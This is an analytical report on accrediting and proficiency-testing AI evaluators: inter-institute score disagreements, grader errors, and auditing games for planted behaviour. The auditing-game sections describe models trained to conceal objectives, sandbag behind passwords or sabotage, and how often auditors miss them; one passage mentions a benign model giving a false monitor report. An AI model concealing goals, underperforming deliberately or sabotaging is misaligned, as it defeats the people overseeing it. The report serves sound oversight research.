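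Much of the disagreement is about which claim the accreditation covers. Under ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body can't waive validation, so it shouldn't accredit any evaluator today for determining whether agents can break into companies. It could reasonably accredit an evaluator for measuring completion rates on a specified set of tasks under a specified protocol. The evaluator would then have to label any statement about real networks as an opinion and document the basis for it. Many readers would miss this distinction, as they do with ordinary laboratory reports, so the report should state the limit next to the score as well as in the scope of accreditation.

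### When methods change faster than scopes

The drawback of a narrow scope is that its task set may be useless within months. Once the best agents complete nearly every task, the score no longer distinguishes between them. If adding a new set to a fixed scope took three months, the evaluator would have to either test the latest agents with old tasks or issue unaccredited reports on the agents people cared about most.

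A flexible scope would help. It might cover cyber tasks completed in an isolated network and checked by a program, and limit how far the evaluator could change the tasks on its own. Version numbers are a convenient way to set that limit. The International Network recommends changing the first number for significant changes to an evaluation's design, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. The evaluator might make the smaller changes itself and go back to the accreditation body whenever the first number changes.

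The evaluator would still have to validate each change, the part of the work with the fewest agreed methods. If a routine update replaces 30 easy tasks with 30 hard ones, the same agent's score might fall from 60 to 45 percent, and a reader could conclude that the latest version of the agent is safer. Running an older agent on both sets of tasks would expose the difference in difficulty, if the evaluator still has access to one. An accreditation body that granted a flexible scope would need assessors who could judge such changes, and it would probably have to review them more than once a year.

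## How far do AI evaluators disagree when they test the same model?

An evaluator can't easily tell how its own prompts and software have affected a score, but a second evaluator testing the same model can help show this. In the clearest public comparison, which is small and already old, three government institutes gave one model the same questions in late 2024. Their first scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points on one test and 9.4 on another, although the errors they stated were all below one point.

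### Three institutes and one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran this pilot in October and November 2024, before its first meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, so none depended on its developer for access. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering.

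| Institute | First score (%) | After joint debugging (%) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | ±0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | ±0.6 |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | None given |

Singapore's low first score was puzzling because its team had used the same eight examples as the Americans. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. A parser is software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. It might reject "$1,200" if the correct answer is stored as "1200". A token limit caps the length of a response, and a low one can cut the model off before it reaches an answer.

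GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so the 6.3-point correction amounts to about 83 questions. Singapore would have had trouble finding the fault alone, because a score of 89.9 percent looks reasonable and running the same software again would have produced much the same number.

However, the teams debugged their work after seeing one another's scores, and people tend to look hardest for mistakes in the result that stands out. If the American software had wrongly accepted a few answers, nobody would have had much reason to check. The physicists who remeasured the gravitational constant hid the answer from their lead researcher to avoid this sort of bias. As a similar precaution, the network discussed registering the methods before testing in later exercises.

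The smaller gap, between the American and British scores, is harder to interpret. It is 1.6 points, or about 21 questions. The network doesn't define its ± figures, but they match the sampling error for 1,319 questions:

√(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) ≈ 0.5 points

√(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) ≈ 0.6 points

If the two errors were independent, the combined error would be √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.78 points. The gap is about twice that, so it would be borderline whether chance could explain it.

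But the errors aren't independent, because both institutes used the same questions. If the set happened to be easy, both scores would be too high. We should therefore compare the runs only on questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The American run missed about 48 questions and the British run about 69. If they missed 30 of the same ones (an invented figure), the British run alone missed 39 others and the American run alone missed 18. The difference is still 21, but its standard error is √(39 + 18) ≈ 7.5 questions, so the ratio of the two is 2.8. With no shared misses the ratio would be 1.9, and with as many as possible it would be 4.6. The network published only totals, so outsiders can't calculate the real ratio, but chance alone is a less likely explanation than the simple comparison suggests.

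One possible cause is that the British institute apparently used different worked examples. After the correction, the two institutes that shared examples were only 0.2 points apart. The ± figures don't include differences in method, just as repeated readings by one chemist don't show the variance between laboratories.

### A nine-point difference from prompting

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on the second test, SQuAD2.0. It asks questions about short passages, and some of the questions have no answer in the passage. Its F1 score gives partial credit to answers that overlap with the expected one.

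| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The American score is 9.4 points above the British one, nearly 19 times their combined stated error of 0.5. The American team had also spent extra time improving its prompts for this test. Because the team changed several things at once, nobody can say how much each change helped. The four worked examples are the main reported difference between Singapore and Britain, and may account for most of the 4.2 points between them.

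These three scores could all be right, unlike three different readings of lead in the same water, because they describe how well the model does with different amounts of help. If the evaluator tuned its prompts on separate questions, the highest score is usually the most relevant one for a dangerous capability, since a determined criminal would also try several prompts. Someone who saw only "73.3 ± 0.4" would not know that the same model could score 82.7. The network suggests reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

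The pilot is a poor guide to the size of disagreements today. The network acknowledged at the time that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate good models. When one evaluator scores 96.4 percent, another can't score more than 3.6 points higher. Evaluators now test agents on tasks that can take hundreds of steps, which gives their choices many more chances to affect the result. (The pilot also included a test in fourteen languages, but only the American institute ran it.)

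### Later exercises had fewer separate runs

After the pilot, the institutes agreed on more of the set-up in advance. The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safety tests in ten languages and some cybersecurity tests. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that fixing the cybersecurity prompts at the start shortened the review afterwards. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the language tests. The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

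| Exercise | Who ran the models | Held constant | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Model, questions | Prompts, software, settings |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore (all ten); Japan and Australia (one each) | Models, questions, settings | Language; slight differences in how institutes hosted the models |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK | Model, settings | Language |
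| Agents, data leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Tasks, basic agent design | Language, models, temperature, grading prompt |
| Agents, cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Models, tasks, baseline settings | Temperature, prompts, tools, token limits |

Agreeing on the set-up makes sense for comparing languages or models, but it removes most of the differences that would show how far evaluators disagree when they work on their own. In the language tests, Japan and Australia repeated Singapore's work in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether hosting the models differently mattered. But the reported results come from a single run per language, so they are little help in judging how much results vary between institutes.

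The number of countries involved can also mislead, because a result that nine participants put their names to may rest on one institute's run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* checked the records of all ten member institutes and found that only four had run models in the second exercise and six in the third. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Canada translated and graded responses in several languages, but neither is recorded as running a model in any of the three exercises, though the records may be incomplete.

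In the agent cybersecurity tests, three institutes ran the models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench with 40 tasks and the easier InterCode with 79. They began with the same settings: ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to a command line and Python. Each institute then changed different settings. This divided the work efficiently, but a difference between two institutes' scores could come from the setting or from something else about how they ran the test.

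Most of the changes had little measurable effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, presumably because the original limit was already generous, unlike the one that caused trouble in the pilot. Seah and colleagues also found no significant effect from changing the prompt, but the uncertainty was large, so they may have missed a real effect. One of the two agents, Model E, averaged 67.5 percent on InterCode with the standard prompt and 62.0 and 62.8 percent with two alternatives. Differences of about five points could easily matter to someone comparing two evaluators' reports.

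Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did affect one agent, but the report is inconsistent about which. According to the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed. The report's list of recommendations reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The detailed analysis is probably right, because it includes the scores and a plausible reason, which is that Model F's other settings already limited how random its output could be.

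### Faults in the test software

Two evaluators can give a model identical questions and still get different scores because their software marks the answers differently. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared three programs for running the same multiple-choice test, MMLU. The model LLaMA 65B scored about 64 percent under two of them and 49 percent under the third. The first two checked which answer letter the model chose, while the third checked the probability it assigned to the full text of each answer. A report that named only the model and the test would have omitted this difference in scoring method, which caused the 15-point gap.

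More can go wrong in tests of agents, because the agent works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network. One InterCode task required a file from the internet. The virtual machine couldn't find the address, although the researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser, and both agents failed all ten attempts. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", an error that Seah and colleagues blame for four failures in ten attempts.

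Each InterCode task is worth 1/79 of the total, or about 1.3 points, so a single blocked download could lower an agent's score by nearly as much as the gap between the American and British scores on GSM8K.

There may have been many such faults. A search for phrases such as "service unavailable" found signs of them in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. A separate scan by an AI model flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest InterCode tasks, but in very few easy ones. An evaluator whose virtual machines had full internet access might have got a noticeably higher score, although some of the gain could have come from agents looking up solutions. Agents may also have turned to the internet only once they were stuck, in which case the blocked connection often wasn't why they failed. Seah and colleagues say that the affected tasks could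 still be solved in other ways, and that a more capable model would probably have found them.

Sharing software would remove many of these differences, but evaluators who share a faulty task will all report the same wrong score, like the laboratories testing the watered-down milk.

### When people and AI graders disagree

Different graders can give the same responses different scores. In the language tests, Singapore used one AI model to grade every response from the two models under test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The grader labelled each response as acceptable or not, meaning roughly whether it avoided helping with something harmful, and as a refusal or not. People who knew the language then graded the same responses.

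The AI grader disagreed with people on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15.0 and Mandarin at 10.6. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the response because of the warning.

Japan's analysis of 400 responses from each model shows how much this can change a score.

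| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Responses the AI grader found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses, graded by people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable responses, graded by AI | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The AI grader missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. An evaluator that relied on it would have scored Model 1 ten points higher than one that relied on people, a bigger gap than prompting caused in the pilot. People also rejected every response that the AI grader rejected, so its only errors were accepting responses it should have rejected.

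The human grades weren't a perfect reference either. According to the Japanese team, graders could see the AI's verdict while they worked, which may have made the two agree more. Most languages had few graders, and the Korean team reports that its reviewers often disagreed and that one changed their mind on a second reading. For one prompt, the right answer depended on the country. The prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the grader of the Cantonese responses was in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

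Agents are probably harder to grade, because a grader has to follow a whole series of actions and decide whether the agent went too far at any point. Seah and colleagues used two AI graders on 156 tasks in each language. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. UK AISI gives averages of about 23 and 28 percent. In one task, somebody asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. People saw this as malicious, but the AI graders classified it as harmless. The disagreement rates were higher than in the earlier exercise, but this doesn't prove that agents are harder to grade, because the models and tasks were also different.

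Some mistakes cancel out, as with the grader of cyber tasks, so these rates don't translate directly into errors in the score. Suppose a grader is wrong about 28 percent of cases, and is too lenient in three quarters of those and too strict in the rest. The pass rate will then be 14 points too high. In practice, the AI graders were too lenient in most languages, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people, so no single correction would work for every language.

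People can also get different scores from the same grades. In the agent report, Canada's analysis gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1 percent, while France's gives 60. One possible reason is that they handled unclassifiable responses differently. If 89 of the 156 responses passed, the rate is 57.1 percent, but leaving out eight unclassifiable ones (eight is my guess) would raise it to 89/148, or 60.1 percent.

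### Developers testing each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company used its own safety tests. The exercise was useful for finding problems that a developer had overlooked in its own models, but it provides little evidence of how far two evaluators would disagree on the same test.

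Evaluation results can depend heavily on what a test counts as success. OpenAI found that the Claude models it tested declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept down their number of wrong answers. If a model answered 30 questions out of 100 and got 27 right (invented figures), two evaluators with the same data could report accuracies of 27 percent and 90 percent, depending on whether they counted the unanswered questions.

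The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since concentrated on common guidance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no fourth joint exercise published by October 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July as they completed their guidance on automated evaluation. They plan to work next on evaluating agents, where different choices of tools, virtual machines and graders can most easily lead two careful evaluators to different results.

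## Could runs on shared models serve as proficiency tests for AI evaluators?

The joint exercises resembled proficiency tests, but the institutes set no pass mark, and ISO/IEC 17043 requires a proficiency test to have criteria fixed in advance. During the 2024 pilot their experts met weekly to coordinate, and according to NIST they wanted to learn how to run tests jointly, not to produce new results. Seah and colleagues say much the same about the exercise with agents. This approach was sensible when nobody was sure what a good method looked like. But it allowed Singapore to correct its first mathematics score after seeing the others. In a proficiency test, the organiser would have judged Singapore on that first score.

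Runs on shared models could probably serve as proficiency tests if an organiser set the criteria first and kept the participants apart. This would be fairly easy for a fixed benchmark but much harder for a search for hidden behaviour, because an evaluator has to get many items right to show that it rarely misses one.

### Setting up a round

An organiser who wants to know how well evaluators measure an agent's ability at cyber tasks could send each of them the same model, with downloadable weights, and the same 100 new tasks. The organiser of a water test has to analyse at least ten bottles to show that they are alike, but copies of the model file are identical, and each participant can confirm this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the organiser's. The file also doesn't deteriorate in transit.

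A model that evaluators can reach only through a company's interface is a worse test item. The company might update it during the round, so early and late participants would test different versions. To detect updates, the organiser could ask the model the same questions every day and chart the answers, but it might miss a small change amid the model's ordinary random variation. The company could also see every participant's prompts. Since much of an evaluator's work involves such models, the organiser may still want to use one occasionally, with all participants testing it in the same few days.

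The organiser then sets the tolerance. Suppose an error of 15 percentage points (an invented figure) in the agent's success rate could lead a developer to choose the wrong safeguards. Dividing the permitted error by three, as in the ISO 13528 example, gives a standard deviation for scoring of 5 points. If everyone runs the same tasks, with five attempts at each, random variation contributes only about 1.3 points.

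Each evaluator should use its routine prompts, tools and graders, unlike in the later joint exercises. But the organiser should limit the effort, or an evaluator could win by spending ten times as much on computing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set such a limit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. They gave a team 160 person-hours to examine five models, counted from when the team received them.

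Participants must also keep their results to themselves until everyone has reported. The organiser would have trouble enforcing this because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, qualified evaluators are few, overlap with developers' staff and often share the same social circles. Sending each participant a different item would make sharing pointless, but the organiser would then have to know the answer for every item without relying on the participants' results.

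### Consensus or the best valid result

A consensus value suits a fixed benchmark with fixed prompts and marking rules. All evaluators should get nearly the same score, so an evaluator whose score is far from the rest probably has a fault in its software.

For a test of capability, the same approach can penalize the best evaluator. Suppose nine evaluators report success rates of about 60 percent, and a tenth, with better tools, gets 75 percent from the same agent. The consensus is about 60, so the tenth evaluator has a z-score of 3 and must investigate its result, while the other nine pass. The laboratory that dissolved the lead particles that the others did not had the same problem.

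The organiser could instead take the best valid result as the assigned value, which better reflects what a criminal with good tools could do. The tenth evaluator would then score 0 and the others about −3. The organiser would have to read the transcripts and run the winning set-up again, since an evaluator could also reach 75 percent by letting the agent look up solutions or by tuning its prompts on the scored tasks. It should do this even if it trusts every evaluator, because the highest of several results tends to be a lucky one. If ten equally good evaluators had random errors with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the highest result would on average be about 2 points too high.

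If none of the participants is very good, even the best result can be well below what the agent can do. One solution is to train the model so that only the organiser knows its full ability. Taylor and colleagues used password-locked models, which do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contains a password. Each locked model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. An organiser could measure the score with the password, say 60 percent, and use that as the assigned value. An evaluator that got only 45 percent without the password would have missed 15 points.

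Sharing a locked model would test elicitation against a known answer, but the test may be too easy. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct worked example restored their locked models' full performance. They warn that such models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

### Searching for planted behaviour

A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour. It is the closest thing AI evaluation has to a water sample with a known amount of lead added. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described training a model to pursue whatever the automated scoring systems used in training would rate highly, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then searched for it in an "auditing game". *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that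 three of the four found it.

Other researchers have since run similar exercises, some with AI agents doing the searching.

| What researchers planted | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective in one model (March 2025) | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| The same hidden objective | AI agents | 13% of single agents found it; 42% success when many pooled their findings |
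| Ten behaviours in test models | An AI agent, with people reviewing its transcripts | Found seven |
| Underperformance in two of five models | One human team | Classified one of five correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after 80 more |
| Sabotage in three of five models | One person with an AI agent, in two hours | Classified all five correctly; the agent alone caught one saboteur |
| 14 behaviours, each in four models | An AI agent | 35.5% success with chat alone, 58.0% with the best added tool |

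The second and third rows come from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post about an Anthropic project. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so the researchers used AI agents to get repeatable results. The agents depended heavily on a search tool for the training data and on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A proficiency test would therefore have to specify what access participants get. An evaluator with only a chat window might fail for reasons unrelated to its skill.

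One of the two sets of five models was harder to classify than the other. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) didn't train their saboteurs to hide, and one Anthropic researcher classified every model correctly in two hours. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would do that only once in 32 tries. Taylor and colleagues had a second team whose job was to fool the searchers, and the searchers did worse than chance with far more time. Comparing scores from two rounds of a proficiency test would therefore be meaningless unless the organiser kept the difficulty about the same, which is easier for chemists because they can put a similar amount of lead in the next batch.

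Treutlein and colleagues' exercise is more realistic in one respect, because the researcher who searched does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, and the AI agent ran with its usual settings. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. It correctly flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall report and average scores obscured this evidence for two of the three saboteurs. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A proficiency test based only on the agent's summary would have failed an evaluator whose normal procedure, which includes a person reading transcripts, worked.

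### Models with nothing to find

An evaluator that reports a hidden problem in every model will never miss one, so the organiser has to include blanks (models with nothing planted in them) and score false alarms separately.

False alarms are common, at least for AI auditors. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. Under two of the prompts, it correctly concluded in about half of its attempts that nothing was hidden. Under a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal, it did so in only 8 percent. Usually it reported a vague aim, such as maximising user engagement, that could plausibly apply to almost any chatbot.

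Sheshadri and colleagues didn't use blanks in their main test. They let their agent make ten guesses about each model and counted it as successful if any of them was right. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but a report that listed ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would be of little use to a customer.

Taylor and colleagues set stricter criteria, which come close to a pass mark. To win, the team had to put the probability of underperformance at at least 90 percent for each locked model and at most 50 percent for each benign one. A referee also had to score the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. In the first phase, the team wrongly accused all three benign models that had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

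Unlike a bottle of pure water, every blank model has faults that nobody planted. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, one of the benign models gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. An evaluator that found such a fault would be right, even though the organiser hadn't listed it. A referee would therefore need to check each unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm, which could take longer than marking the rest of the round.

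### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviour, like lead added to soil, may be too easy to find, because researchers usually add the behaviour at the end of a model's training, with a short round of training on one narrow subject.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the training technique matters. They used seven techniques to train 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian dishes when discussing food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into an earlier stage of training, and usually much harder when a model had learned it from another model's answers.

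An evaluator might therefore score high mainly because the organiser used an easy recipe. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the AI agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest of four recipes and 22.2 percent for the hardest. For the hardest recipe, the agent did worse with most of the added tools than with chat alone. An evaluator that chose its tools by practising on easy models could therefore do worse on difficult ones.

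Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 models that other researchers had released. On average these kept about 86 percent of the original model's score for ordinary conversation, but only 47 percent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. An evaluator could notice that someone had tampered with such a model without knowing what behaviour they had planted.

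The damage doesn't always make the search easier. In a different set of 19 models, one interpretability tool worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original. An organiser therefore can't assume that planted behaviours are always too easy to find and lower every score slightly to compensate.

Wang and colleagues propose checks for planted models, which an organiser could use to decide whether a model is good enough to be a reference material:

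- The behaviour appears reliably when its trigger is present and rarely when it isn't.
- The model still does about as well as the original on general knowledge and conversation.
- Its written reasoning and internal activity on unrelated subjects don't give the behaviour away.

The checks were designed for interpretability research, so somebody would have to show that they also work for proficiency tests. Even a model that passes all of them only resembles the original, and its planted behaviour may still differ from one that arose by accident. One way to find out would be to wait until people discover real faults in released models, then see whether the evaluators that did best on planted behaviours had also been the most likely to catch those faults. That would take years and a lot of record-keeping, but it's hard to see what else would settle the question.

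### Fifty-nine models

Suppose an evaluator misses 5 percent of hidden behaviours. Its chance of finding all of *n* independent ones is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An evaluator therefore has to find 59 out of 59 items to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its miss rate is below 5 percent. If it misses one, it needs 93 items. To show that its false alarm rate is also below 5 percent, it would need 59 blanks as well, with no false alarms.

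Existing exercises are far too small. The Anthropic researcher found three saboteurs out of three, which by the same calculation only shows that the miss rate is below 63 percent. AuditBench has 56 models, close to the number needed, but they contain just 14 different behaviours. If an evaluator that can find flattery in one model can find it in all four that have it, there are only 14 independent items, and a perfect score would show a miss rate below about 19 percent.

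Requiring a perfect score would often fail even good evaluators. One with a true miss rate of 2 percent would find all 59 only 30 percent of the time. Testing 59 models would also take about 2,800 hours, roughly a year and a half of one person's time, not counting blanks. That estimate assumes the pace of the team in Taylor and colleagues' study, which spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each.

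If the organiser spread the items over several rounds, with six planted models per round and two rounds a year, an evaluator would take about five years to reach 59. By then it would probably have replaced most of its tools and some of its staff. It seems better to accept a weaker claim for whole models and use smaller items where possible. For example, an organiser could send 59 transcripts in which an agent had done something harmful, mixed with as many harmless ones, and ask the evaluator to tell them apart. A person spending 15 minutes on each could read all 118 in about 30 hours. This would test only the grading, but that might be the most useful place to start because people and AI graders disagree so often.

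Capability tests need far fewer models, because a success rate over 500 attempts is a number and not just a hit or a miss.

### Few participants, and items that wear out

A scheme might struggle to reach the 15 or so participants that chemists want for a consensus value, even if all ten members of the international network (UK AISI, 2026) took part alongside some private evaluators. A test that uses a planted behaviour doesn't need a consensus value, because the answer is already known. Anonymity would be harder to protect, since evaluators who know one another's tools could probably guess who was behind each code number.

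ILAC says that proficiency testing can be difficult in sectors with few laboratories, and that other checks on validity then matter more. It also gives an example of a partial solution, in which laboratories that test whether electrical equipment causes or suffers interference may be able to take part only with simple objects and a limited number of quantities. AI evaluators could likewise start with a simple agent and short tasks, even if their real work involves agents that run for days.

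Having few participants also raises the price for each. If a round cost $300,000 to prepare (an invented figure), 300 laboratories could share it for $1,000 each, but ten evaluators would pay $30,000 each. The organiser can't spread the cost over several rounds by reusing the models, because participants will know the answers. The AuditBench models are already public, so they are good for practice but poor as secret items. An evaluator might recognise one, or might have developed its tools on the same set.

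Even a secret model becomes outdated as a test, because skill at getting good results from a two-year-old chatbot may reveal little about how an evaluator would handle the newest agent. The organiser would have to keep planting behaviours in newer models and checking that this hasn't damaged them. By contrast, a water laboratory's customers will still want it to measure lead in ten years.

### The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, and blind tests

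In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed proficiency tests for individual evaluators, modelled on those for forensic laboratories. Evaluators would have to show they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret the results, and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. The organisers would come from an accredited certification body and follow ISO/IEC 17043.

Testing individuals makes sense for tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether a transcript shows sabotage or a clumsy mistake. It could also reveal that an evaluation organisation's good reputation depends on one person. It would be less useful for finding software faults. In the 2024 pilot, Singapore's low score came from output parsing and token limits, and its staff could have passed an individual examination while those problems remained in their program. A scheme should therefore also test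 the whole organisation with its usual tools.

Kalkar and colleagues also want organisers to hide tests in evaluators' routine work where feasible. The forensic laboratory in Houston does this, but it handles many cases and gets them from the police in a standard form. With Houston's target of 5 percent, an AI evaluator that did 20 evaluations a year would have one blind test a year.

An evaluator would also usually know which model it was testing. The developer normally tells it, and an evaluator with the weights could often identify a well-known model from the structure of the file. Taylor and colleagues forbade their team to work out which original models the ones it received were based on, because the team could then have compared the two sets of scores. Such a rule works in a friendly research exercise, but is hard to enforce when an evaluator's business depends on passing.

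A more practical approach is to disguise only part of the test, so that the evaluator knows which model it has but not whether anyone has planted something in this copy. During an ordinary evaluation, the developer could substitute an altered copy for a day or two. Because the developer would then know the answer to a test of its own evaluator, an outside referee should choose the alteration and keep a sealed record of it. The referee would also have to step in before the evaluator published an alarming report about the altered copy, which nobody planned to release. A much simpler test, which could run every week, would be to slip a few transcripts with known verdicts into the thousands that an evaluator already reads.

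### What a pass would be worth

An evaluator that passed a capability round would have shown that it could get close to the best known score for that model on those tasks. That would help a developer choose between evaluators, and the round would probably catch faults like Singapore's before they affected a real report. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that applying a method properly doesn't show that the method supports the intended claim, such as a claim about break-ins at real companies.

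A pass in a search for planted behaviour would be weaker evidence, because the items are few and may not be natural. It should still be some evidence if the round included blanks and several training recipes. A failure would be easier to interpret. If an evaluator misses open sabotage in a test it knows about, or reports secret goals in most of the untouched models, customers have good reason not to rely on its next report.

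Customers should also compare the conditions of the test with those of the real evaluation. Suppose an evaluator passed with access to the weights and 160 person-hours, and a developer then gives it three days and a chat window. The pass is very weak evidence of how many hidden behaviours it would find in those three days, so the evaluator's report should state the access and time it had in both the test and the evaluation.

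## Who accredits or licenses AI evaluators today?

The developer that hires an AI evaluator usually decides whether the evaluator is qualified. Accreditation bodies have begun to work in related fields. Several American states have passed laws on outside assessment, but the most detailed of those laws doesn't require criteria for evaluators until 2028.

### Accreditation that already exists

In November 2025, UKAS accredited BSI, a British standards and certification company, to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. An AI management system is a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI, including rules on who must approve a new model and how staff report problems. UKAS assessed BSI against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements specific to bodies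 that certify AI management systems.

This accreditation concerns BSI's ability to judge a company's procedures. If BSI audited a developer that was about to release an agent, the auditors might check that the developer has a rule for testing agents before release and that staff follow it, but they wouldn't have to find out whether the agent can break into a server. UKAS's announcement obscures this by describing ISO/IEC 42001 as "ensuring that systems are safe", which a standard for management systems can't do. UKAS's chief executive also speaks of "accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001", although BSI is accredited to ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard its customers have to meet.

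Some biometric laboratories, such as BixeLab in Australia and CLR Labs in France, are closer to AI evaluators because they test the technology itself and are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. A typical biometric test checks whether a face recognition system matches two photographs of the same person, or whether a mask can fool it. The laboratory knows who is in each photograph, so it can count the errors. An evaluator testing whether an AI agent could break into a typical company has no set of known answers to compare its results with.

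NVIDIA, which makes AI hardware and software, also has an accredited inspection lab. In June 2025, ANAB (2025) expanded the scope of the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Inspectors examine a product or design and decide whether it meets set requirements, often using professional judgement. The expansion added safety standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural machines, such as forklifts, humanoid robots and tractors. An inspector might check whether a driverless forklift still stops safely when a sensor fails.

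NVIDIA owns the laboratory, which inspects how other companies' technology works with NVIDIA's Halos system. A vice president at NVIDIA described this work as independent evaluation. But ISO/IEC 17020 allows inspection bodies to have different degrees of independence, so accreditation under it doesn't make the laboratory independent of NVIDIA.

None of these accreditations covers the usual work of an AI evaluator, such as testing a general-purpose model on cyber tasks or searching it for hidden behaviour. "Accredited for AI" in an advertisement could refer to any of the kinds of work above.

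### American laws and bills

The California entries in the table follow the statutes, and most of the others follow a summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Who approves evaluators | Outside assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Optional | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register with the same agency | Optional | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
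| Connecticut pilot | The state, which may select up to five | Measured against the state's risk standards | Passed in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No approving body reported | Compulsory every year for large frontier developers | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | To be studied | None yet | Law; orders a study only |
| Ohio HB 628 | The state, through a voluntary licence | No duty reported | Introduced in December 2025 |
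| Great American AI Act | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Covers catastrophic risk | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Department of Commerce | Compulsory every six months for large frontier developers | Introduced in July 2026 |

Of the five state laws, only Illinois's clearly requires a developer to undergo an assessment. California's laws cover the evaluators in more detail.

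### Designation in California

California's governor approved SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The law defines an IVO as an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

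By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements, criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The statute sets no date for the first designation, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for would-be IVOs to receive designation.

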